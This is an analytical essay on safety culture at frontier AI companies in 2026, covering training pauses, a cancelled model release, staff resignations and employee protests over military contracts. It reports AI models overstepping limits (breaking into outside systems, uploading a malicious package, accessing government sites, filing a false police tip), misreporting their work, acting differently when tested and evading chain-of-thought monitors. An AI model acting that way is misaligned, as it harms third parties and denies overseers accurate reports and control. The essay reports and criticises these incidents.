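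The problem Coxon raised, that models can detect when they are being tested, is a newer reason to learn from real use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than in September's GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves well only during tests, its developers may not see the fault until people use it for real work. But OpenAI also found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, so faults that tests miss may also be hard to spot after release.

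Robinson's point that some failures allow no second attempt applies especially to cyberattacks, because OpenAI could close an attacker's account afterward but could not take back stolen records. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this rating means that the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

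OpenAI responded by initially limiting Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It conceded that this would stop some agencies and businesses from using them to repair their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). By setting limits without waiting for a serious attack, OpenAI accepted part of Robinson's criticism.

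The steps were close together, though. On 3 September OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that before the end of the month the company had launched two more models, Sol and Luna, and was preparing another. A few days may be enough to catch a fault that appears in many conversations, such as flattery, but are unlikely to be enough to catch one that an attacker needs weeks to find.

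Staged release also does not help with failures during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI said its later tests indicated that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. If so, its customers were using models with stronger safeguards than its researchers were. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and that the company's monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools.

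### What OpenAI paused and cancelled

OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026 and again in late September. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which to resume. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

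On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold. Other research and work on customer products continued, Fortune (2026) reported.

OpenAI said the security work had delayed its research, and estimated that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is not much for a company of OpenAI's size.

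The August slowdown is good evidence in OpenAI's favour because the company did what it had earlier said in writing it would do. This gives employees who doubt the leaders' integrity some reason to reconsider. But the delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after the first warning and said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

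In the week of 21 September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. It had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but gave no date. The pause was still in force on 5 October, according to KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

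On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Beaumont called this a delay, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the Wall Street Journal article that broke the story, reported that the company had dropped the release altogether and would work on the safety of later models instead. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse about continuing tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

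OpenAI's researchers raised these concerns during internal testing, and Jain explained the decision to reporters. Beaumont does not say which person or committee made the final decision. If Jain could stop the launch over product managers' objections, safety staff at OpenAI have real authority. If Altman decided alone, the episode shows only that he agreed with the safety staff this time.

OpenAI's next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came with a safety report dated 17 November (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). The original plan was to launch an improved Astra in October, so customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer than planned. In the meantime, OpenAI published a safety report for another model in the same series, GPT-6.1 Terra.

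It is less clear that the extra weeks fixed the problem. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. The new fault may be much milder, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, but a sceptical employee could fairly ask whether the model had improved enough or OpenAI had lowered its standard. Mowshowitz thought even the similar scores were bad news, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

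Anthropic initially took a different line, saying in mid-August that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 1 September it disclosed that it had paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company told reporters it had used the pause to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs models.

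Companies could make such pauses more convincing by publishing the dates. TechSpot complained that OpenAI had not said when its August slowdown began or when it expected to return to its normal pace. Without that information, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company sacrificed anything by pausing or had planned the gap anyway.

### Publishing their own failures

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

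In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models' behaviour was misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It did not blame the misconfiguration alone. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which did not include a separate incident that UK government testers had reported.

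A month later, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

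In one of these cases, in July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's disclosure of the tip is strong evidence of openness. The police might never have connected a spam message with an AI company, so Anthropic could probably have kept the embarrassing episode quiet. A company has less choice about admitting a break-in when the victim already knows. In Reason's terms, the false tip was a near miss, and willingness to report near misses is part of a safety culture.

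The same case reflects badly on Anthropic's monitoring, but how badly depends on when in the two months staff noticed the tip. If they did not notice it for most of that time, the company was running a model on the live internet without adequately watching what it did. If they noticed early and told the police late, the fault lay in the company's reporting. The police complaint covers both possibilities, so it does not show which one occurred.

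Under the rules it announced in August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The two and a half hours in Robinson's account would be well outside these limits, if the rules were already in force when his alarm sounded.

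A company can disclose only what it has noticed, so outside checks matter even when its leaders are honest. Two independent testing organisations published analyses of the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reported. One was METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic agreed to work with METR on an independent review of Anthropic's own incidents. OpenAI also notified more than 100 institutions about its rogue agents, The News International reported. Those institutions can compare what OpenAI told them with their own records, which is a better check than relying on a company's word that its impact was minimal.

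### Slowing down alone or together

If Anthropic stopped training new models tomorrow, its customers and many of its researchers could move to OpenAI, Google or a Chinese company, and the technology might arrive only slightly later, from people who took less care. AI leaders conclude that a serious slowdown needs an agreement or a law. Altman suggested in his 2023 essay that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. In an April 2026 plan for cybersecurity, OpenAI predicted that the most advanced cyber abilities would soon extend beyond a few American companies, because techniques spread and competitors adapt.

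Altman backed a slowdown in September 2026, warning that companies did not yet have adequate safeguards for the most capable systems. President Donald Trump resisted the idea and stressed America's leadership in AI, KOGO reported.

An agreement between companies to delay new products, even for safety, could also violate American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

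Both could be right, because they may have had different measures in mind. OpenAI does not need its rivals' consent to improve its monitoring or cancel a launch, but it would have to talk to them before they could all halt training on the same day.

On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Competitors do not break American antitrust law merely by saying or doing similar things, so the subscribers will need evidence that the companies reached an understanding. Even a weak case could make company lawyers nervous about safety talks with competitors and give a reluctant executive a respectable reason to avoid them.

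In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, most of the antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies which kinds of discussion are safe, such as sharing details of an incident, without letting them agree on launch dates or prices. A law requiring every company to pause would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would not need to make a deal with each other.

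A company can still slow down on its own for a limited time. If it is two months ahead, it can spend up to two months on extra testing before a rival overtakes it. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that a company can do this without falling behind. It slowed parts of its work for several weeks while Anthropic was saying that a pause was unnecessary, and then released a model that it considered better than Anthropic's. But this is a single case, the pause was partial, and a company that can pause for a few weeks without falling behind may not be able to pause for a year. Anthropic had also stopped some training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described it as the second leading lab to reveal such a pause.

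The argument from competition also depends on rivals being less careful. If the leaders of OpenAI and the leaders of Anthropic each believe the other company is less careful, at least one company's leaders are wrong.

### Telling a constraint from an excuse

Competition can put real pressure on leaders and still be an excuse for decisions they would have made anyway. The most direct evidence would come from a company that slowed down alone. If OpenAI lost large customers, researchers or investors during its pauses, and they said they left because of the delay, then slowing down does hurt a company's ability to compete. If it lost almost nobody, its leaders have more freedom to slow down than they claim.

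Comparing the time a company spends on safety tests with the size of its lead would also help show whether competition limits its testing. If a company wants to test for longer but fears being overtaken, its tests should get longer when its rivals suffer setbacks or pause. If it tests for the same two weeks whether it is far ahead or level, competition is probably not limiting its testing.

Records from the time of a decision are more reliable than leaders' later explanations. Suppose a safety team asked for another month and the chief executive refused in writing, citing a rival's launch and estimating how many customers the company would lose. That would support the leaders' claim that competition drove the decision, even if the decision was wrong. If the records mention only a sales target or a developer conference, competition looks more like an excuse.

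Competition is also a poor explanation for neglecting precautions that cost little, such as giving the dates of a pause or naming the person who decided to cancel a model. It might explain why a company is reluctant to spend a fifth more on computing to monitor its models.

Leaders who say they need a law to slow everyone down should support, both publicly and in private meetings with legislators, one that would bind their own company. Outsiders can sometimes check this from leaked drafts and lobbying records. Most of the other evidence is in company files, which employees are more likely than the public to see.

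## Whether worried employees should stay or leave

People who think AI could kill everyone disagree about whether to work at the companies building it. Yoshua Bengio, whose deep learning research helped make today's models possible, wants safety-minded employees to leave. Evan Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science.

### Bengio's case for leaving

On 8 October 2026 Bengio published an open letter in Transformer, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He addressed it to researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. His argument has five premises:

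1. The companies are building ever more capable systems that they do not know how to control. As Bengio had told the UN Security Council on 23 September, they admit the risk is catastrophic but offer no convincing technical solution.
2. Safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship.
3. The companies' reasons for racing are bad ones. Each American company says that it must get there before China and before its less moral rivals, but Bengio thinks no company or country is ready to build this technology safely.
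4. Governments are not on track to regulate in time.
5. Researchers who leave have somewhere better to go. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and says Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work.

Bengio does not condemn people who stay, and concedes that they have "access to vastly more information and resources" than the public. He asks them to examine their motives, which he says he failed to do himself. For years he played down colleagues' warnings so he could continue research he loved, and he changed his mind only when ChatGPT came out.

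An employee could accept all five premises and still have a good reason to stay. Even if safety teams are failing to slow the race, one member might catch a dangerous fault that nobody else would have noticed. Bengio also has an interest in whether employees leave, because LawZero recruits from the same small pool of researchers.

### Hubinger's reasons for staying

Hubinger replied to Coxon's resignation the next day. He wrote, "Jacob is correct here," and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

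His 10% is a personal judgement, but it is close to other researchers' estimates. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe when asked specifically about humans losing control of AI.

Believing that an employer is trying its best is a weak reason to stay if its best may not be enough. A stronger reason may be that an employee can help find the company's safety mistakes. Hubinger, posting as evhub on the forum LessWrong, wrote that one of his team's core responsibilities was to identify where Anthropic might be making a mistake about safety, and he invited criticism from anyone. Few outsiders could do that work as well, because they cannot see the company's unreleased models or hear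 its plans.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. According to *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), many safety researchers feel caught by the same fear. They expect less conscientious people to replace them if they quit, but they may take part in enormous harm if they stay.

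Joe Benton, whom Hubinger once managed, chose a third course. He left Anthropic in late August to join METR, the independent testing organisation, because he doubted politicians would restrain AI companies while nobody outside could see what the companies were building. An outside evaluator keeps some of an insider's access without helping to build the product, but for now much of that access depends on the companies' consent.

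### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. The threat of exit strengthens voice because it gives managers a reason to listen. OpenAI's staff used this threat to get Altman back in November 2023.

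When critics leave an organization, they can also weaken the pressure on it from within. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about poor service switched to lorries, so the railways lost their fiercest critics, and public money cushioned the loss of revenue. An AI company that can raise billions whatever its safety staff think is in a similar position. The safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 did not stop the company from growing, and their departure left fewer people inside to argue with its leaders.

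In Hirschman's account, loyalty keeps people in an organisation long enough to try "voice", his term for pushing for change from within. Loyalty can also keep them there too long. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government, where colleagues came to expect their objections and discounted them in advance. The same could happen to a safety researcher who objects to every launch but never resigns.

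Hirschman also saw that leaving does not protect people from some kinds of harm. A researcher who resigns from Anthropic is as exposed as anyone else to what Anthropic builds. That is a good reason to stay and try to prevent the worst, but a dangerous one, because the worse the company behaves, the more the researcher will feel needed.

### Whether someone else would do the job

Staying at a company achieves little if a replacement would do the job just as well. Employees who stay sometimes argue that leaving would change nothing because the company would hire someone else, but this supports staying only if the replacement would be about as skilled and less careful. Suppose a safety researcher finds ten serious faults a year and the replacement would find eight. If the researcher stays, two more faults are found each year, and the researcher should compare that with what they could do elsewhere.

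Skilled researchers are hard to replace. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed researchers at frontier AI companies off the record, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that talent is "incredibly scarce", as the salaries show. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who remain. This supports Bengio's view that leaving could slow the companies, but it also means a company could struggle to replace a good safety researcher.

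The effect of leaving depends on the employee's job. The company loses someone who was making its models more capable when a pretraining researcher such as Coxon leaves, but if a safety researcher leaves, it may build models just as fast and check them less carefully.

The number of safety researchers a company already has also matters. One reader replying to evhub worried that Anthropic had hired so much of the field, particularly its best people, that AI safety as a whole might suffer. If that is right, the next good researcher would probably contribute more at an outside evaluator or a university than at Anthropic.

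### Whether staff can change decisions

Staff at AI companies sometimes change what their employer does. OpenAI's researchers helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra, although the testers who had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o did not stop its release.

Staff have had less success in changing how fast the companies develop AI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some training while they investigated break-ins by their models, partly in response to growing concern. The signatories had stayed in their jobs, so this counts in favour of staying, although the break-ins alone might have led to the pauses. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

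Another reader who replied to evhub praised the team's work but doubted that it would challenge the core beliefs behind Anthropic's strategy. A team can be good at finding faults in a model without asking whether the company should build the next one.

Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If he is right, people who stay to persuade their leaders face a further difficulty, because those leaders have already heard the argument and accepted much of it. Worried employees would then do more good by making it easier for companies to be cautious, for instance by inventing a safeguard that rivals will copy, than by explaining the danger again.

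### Pay, friendship and judgement

Sun found that some researchers keep building AI because they are optimistic about what it will do for humanity, and others because they think it is coming whatever they do. Some want to secure their own future before automation creates a "permanent underclass". A smaller group she met did not much mind whether humans stay in control. The interviews were off the record, so nobody else can check them. They also do not establish how common each motive is, because Sun spoke to friends and acquaintances as well as strangers.

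The wish for security does not seem to fade with wealth. A financial adviser told Axios that even engineers with a lot of company stock often ask what would happen if their luck changed. Leaving before their shares vest can cost them a fortune, so it is easy to find reasons to stay.

Money is only part of why worried employees stay. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that people at AI companies engage in what psychologists call "motivated cognition", pushing away thoughts that threaten their self-image. Friendships at work make this easier, because an engineer who eats lunch every day with kind, clever people who believe their company is the careful one will find it hard to conclude that they are all doing harm.

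Some employees have tried to allow for their own bias. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to work on Claude's character at Anthropic in November 2025. He thought the kind of technology Anthropic was building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He planned to accept shares in the company and acknowledged that they might distort his judgement, but said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave.

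Hubinger's risk estimate is hard to explain by self-interest, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he gave it. According to Benton, he had worked on these problems for almost a decade, starting long before there was money in them. Bias would be more likely to affect his belief that Anthropic is trying its best, because that belief lets him keep his job, his colleagues and a clear conscience. People who have left can be biased too, because they have given up money and friends and want to think it was worth it.

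### What changed after the resignations

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. The blogger attributes the difference to people inside the companies who confirmed what Coxon wrote, and counts Hubinger, Marks and Benton among them, though Benton had left Anthropic by then.

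That is probably part of the explanation. Sharma's letter was also much vaguer, and CNN (2026) noted that he did not say why he was leaving. Coxon was blunt, the Wall Street Journal had an interview ready 18 minutes before he posted, and the summer's break-ins had already made people nervous. Still, Coxon's exit was more effective because some of his colleagues had stayed. Hubinger and Marks worked at Anthropic and could have kept quiet, so their confirmation carried weight.

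Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a string of further warnings from staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI within two days. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution".

The companies' leaders also changed what they said in public, but they did not adopt Coxon's remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, yet Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that he had not said what people should do. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself, which he said "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. paddo concluded that this agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

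That verdict came only five days after the resignation, but little in the following weeks clearly contradicts it. The August pauses came before Coxon left. The misbehaviour of OpenAI's own models is enough to explain its September pause and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, both of which came before David Robinson's essay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about six weeks after the essay.

In October, 400 scientists called for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) links their letter to the recent security incidents, not to the resignations. Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's thread "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI development.

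The resignations therefore clearly affected public attention and what people inside the companies would say openly. There is much less evidence that they led any company to train a model more slowly. The attention could still lead to a law, but that would take longer than a few months.

### A researcher who can block one release a year

Suppose a respected safety researcher can stop one bad release a year, but also attracts talented people to the company by working there. Whether the researcher should stay depends partly on how these two effects compare.

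Say the bad release would have a 10 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the researcher left, somebody else would have a 60% chance of stopping it. By staying, the researcher therefore reduces the risk of catastrophe by 4 in 10,000 each year.

Hubinger's figure of 10% over a decade is roughly 1% a year, or 100 in 10,000. The extra recruits would cancel out the benefit of the blocked release if they sped up the race enough to raise that risk by a twenty-fifth, or 4 in 10,000. A handful of recruits at one company among several would probably add much less. If they raise the risk by a two-hundredth, they add 0.5 in 10,000, and staying is better unless the researcher could remove more than 3.5 in 10,000 by working elsewhere.

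In this example, the researcher's power to block the release matters more than the recruits, and that power is easy to overestimate. If there is a 95% chance that a colleague would have stopped the release anyway, the benefit of staying falls to 0.5 in 10,000, and the effect of the recruits cancels it. If the company releases the same model with the same fault a month later, staying has almost no benefit.

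The researcher can improve the odds by refusing to appear in recruitment campaigns and by telling every candidate how dangerous they think the work is. They can also ask the chief executive to put the power to block a release in writing, and warn that they will resign publicly if anyone overrides it. The threat is more believable if they can afford to lose their unvested shares. They should write down what would make them leave and give a copy to a friend outside the company, who will find it easier to notice when those conditions are met.

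On those terms, the researcher should stay until the company first overrides them on a serious danger, and then leave. An employee who has no such power and works on making models more capable, as Coxon did, has a much weaker case for staying.

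## Employee protests over military contracts, surveillance and jobs

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 because Google sells AI to the American and Israeli militaries, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She had joined in 2023 and worked on AI for routing electricity more efficiently. She objected to what the company was already doing, and employees can distrust executives over their choice of customers even if they think superintelligence will never arrive.

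### Who should decide what AI is for

The protesters argue that people who build AI share responsibility for what it does, so they should have a say in who uses it. Google employees wrote in April 2026 that their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter*, 2026). Some also feel the job changed after they took it. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff had long taken pride in "doing AI for good" and now feared the military would use their improvements to harm people (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

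Employers answer that nobody elected the engineers. Voters choose a government, which commands the armed forces under laws that a legislature can change. If a few hundred programmers could decide what the military may do with AI, they would have power over national defence without answering to the public. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that Pentagon officials have made the same complaint about the companies themselves, objecting to too much private influence over critical government work. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman warned against companies abandoning democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

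Executives also claim the right to decide what their companies sell. "Like every company, we decide what products and services to offer," Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff in September 2025 (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Executives answer to a board, and they see contracts and legal advice that most employees never read.

Smith's argument is hard to reconcile with the appeal to elected governments. If a company may refuse a customer, the government does not have the final say over what it sells, and the dispute is about who inside the company decides. Elections also settle less than they seem to when the law is out of date. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can lawfully buy data about people from commercial brokers and have AI analyse it, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. A promise to permit only "lawful" uses would still allow this.

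The democratic argument is strong against employees who want to control what a government may do, but much weaker against those who only refuse to take part, because the government can hire someone else. The argument also gives executives no reason to hide a contract's general terms from the people whose work they are selling, although some military details have to stay secret.

### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

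In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The following spring, employees told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a letter that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They also wrote that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties", according to the text in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018).

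More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's Maven contract, and at least a dozen resigned. Fortune (2018) reported that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff on 1 June 2018 that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". This was less than the staff had asked for, because Google still finished the work it had agreed to do. The Intercept (2018) noted that Google had not ruled out other military AI contracts.

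Google then published a set of AI principles that ruled out several applications, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". The pledge did not rule out all warfare technology. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned after Google signed a new Pentagon contract in 2026, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that later in 2018 Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract because of the principles.

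On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. An interviewer later asked him whether he had compromised, since DeepMind had joined Google in 2014 on the promise that its technology would not serve military purposes. Hassabis said that the world had become more dangerous and democracies could not count on winning. He added, "Nothing's changed about our principles," explaining that they had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

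Turner objects that a principle is a commitment made in advance so that nobody can argue their way out of it when the benefits look large. Turner is right about this. A more dangerous world may be a good reason to drop a ban on weapons work, and many employees would accept it. But Google did drop the ban, and a leader who denies that gives staff a reason to doubt his integrity, even if they agree with the new policy.

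### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two limits in its existing contract, on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon set a deadline of 27 February. When Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon told the armed forces and defence contractors to stop using its products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged the label in court.

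Employees of Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI took its side in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight" (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). The letter began with nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google, according to The Decoder, and had almost 900 by 10 March.

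On the day of the deadline, Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. It said the contract protected those limits, but some outside analysts found wide loopholes in the wording, Turner writes. Staff who had signed the letter to stop the Pentagon from playing one company off against another had reason to feel that their employer had done the opposite of what they asked.

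Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware work in OpenAI's robotics division, resigned on 7 March after the company's deal with the Pentagon. Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026) quotes her as writing that AI "has an important role in national security", but that surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She criticised the decision as rushed but did not accuse Altman of dishonesty, and she expressed deep respect for him. OpenAI said it had no plans to replace her, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's robotics hardware lead resigns following deal with the Department of Defense*.

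The protests had some effect. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Customers were also boycotting ChatGPT, so the protests were not the only pressure on the company. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a real guarantee against some kinds of mass domestic surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract, and that other clauses could undermine the guarantee.

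### Google's classified contract

At Google, Turner tried to stop a similar deal before the company signed it. He reasoned that executives would accept losing 100 ordinary engineers but not one star, so he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who in 2018 had signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues joined Turner's petition asking Dean to block any deal that crossed the two red lines. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a bold step for a senior executive of a competitor.

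Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for terms that Google could offer the Pentagon. It would have required human control over each use of force and barred the military from using Google's AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. A review body of seven senior staff would have advised on contracts, and if executives overruled it, all of Google's AI employees would have been informed in a yearly report. The proposal still allowed missile defence, logistics and much intelligence work. Turner sent it to Hassabis, who referred it to two senior policy staff. Turner says they never assessed it, though he acknowledges that readers cannot check his account of private conversations.

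On Monday 27 April, more than 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work (AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026)). Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

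The contract says that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google has no right to veto lawful operations, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. In a memo to staff, Google said it "proudly" works with the military and would continue to.

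The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said many employees did not know about the contract even after Google had signed it, because the company never clearly told them, and that it felt as if Google had made the deal "in the dark". This secrecy probably damaged trust as much as the terms did, since staff who first hear of a contract from a newspaper will wonder what else they have not heard about.

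Google's leaders have turned down some military work. On 11 February the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg saw and Turner cites show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Such a review can stop a project that is plainly a weapon, but reviewers have much less to examine when a customer buys a general-purpose model and keeps its uses secret.

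### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft employees in a group called No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud platform, had campaigned for months against the company's ties to the Israeli military. Their petition drew 1,527 signatures, according to Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud*.

In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. By July the unit had the equivalent of about 200 million hours of audio stored in the Netherlands. Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate. Protesters occupied the office of Microsoft president Brad Smith, and the company dismissed four employees. In all, more than a dozen employees lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests over Gaza, according to Value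 the Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*.

On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after finding evidence that supported parts of the reporting. Progressive International (2025), an activist organisation, credited the workers, but Smith credited The Guardian. He wrote that Microsoft would not otherwise have known to look, because it cannot read its customers' data (*Microsoft cuts cloud services to Israeli military unit over Palestinian surveillance*).

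The timing favours Smith's explanation, since Microsoft changed course within two months of the article after resisting its staff for much longer. But the campaign may have made the article harder to ignore. Microsoft could also give in easily, because it could say that the customer had broken its terms of service without conceding that employees may choose its customers.

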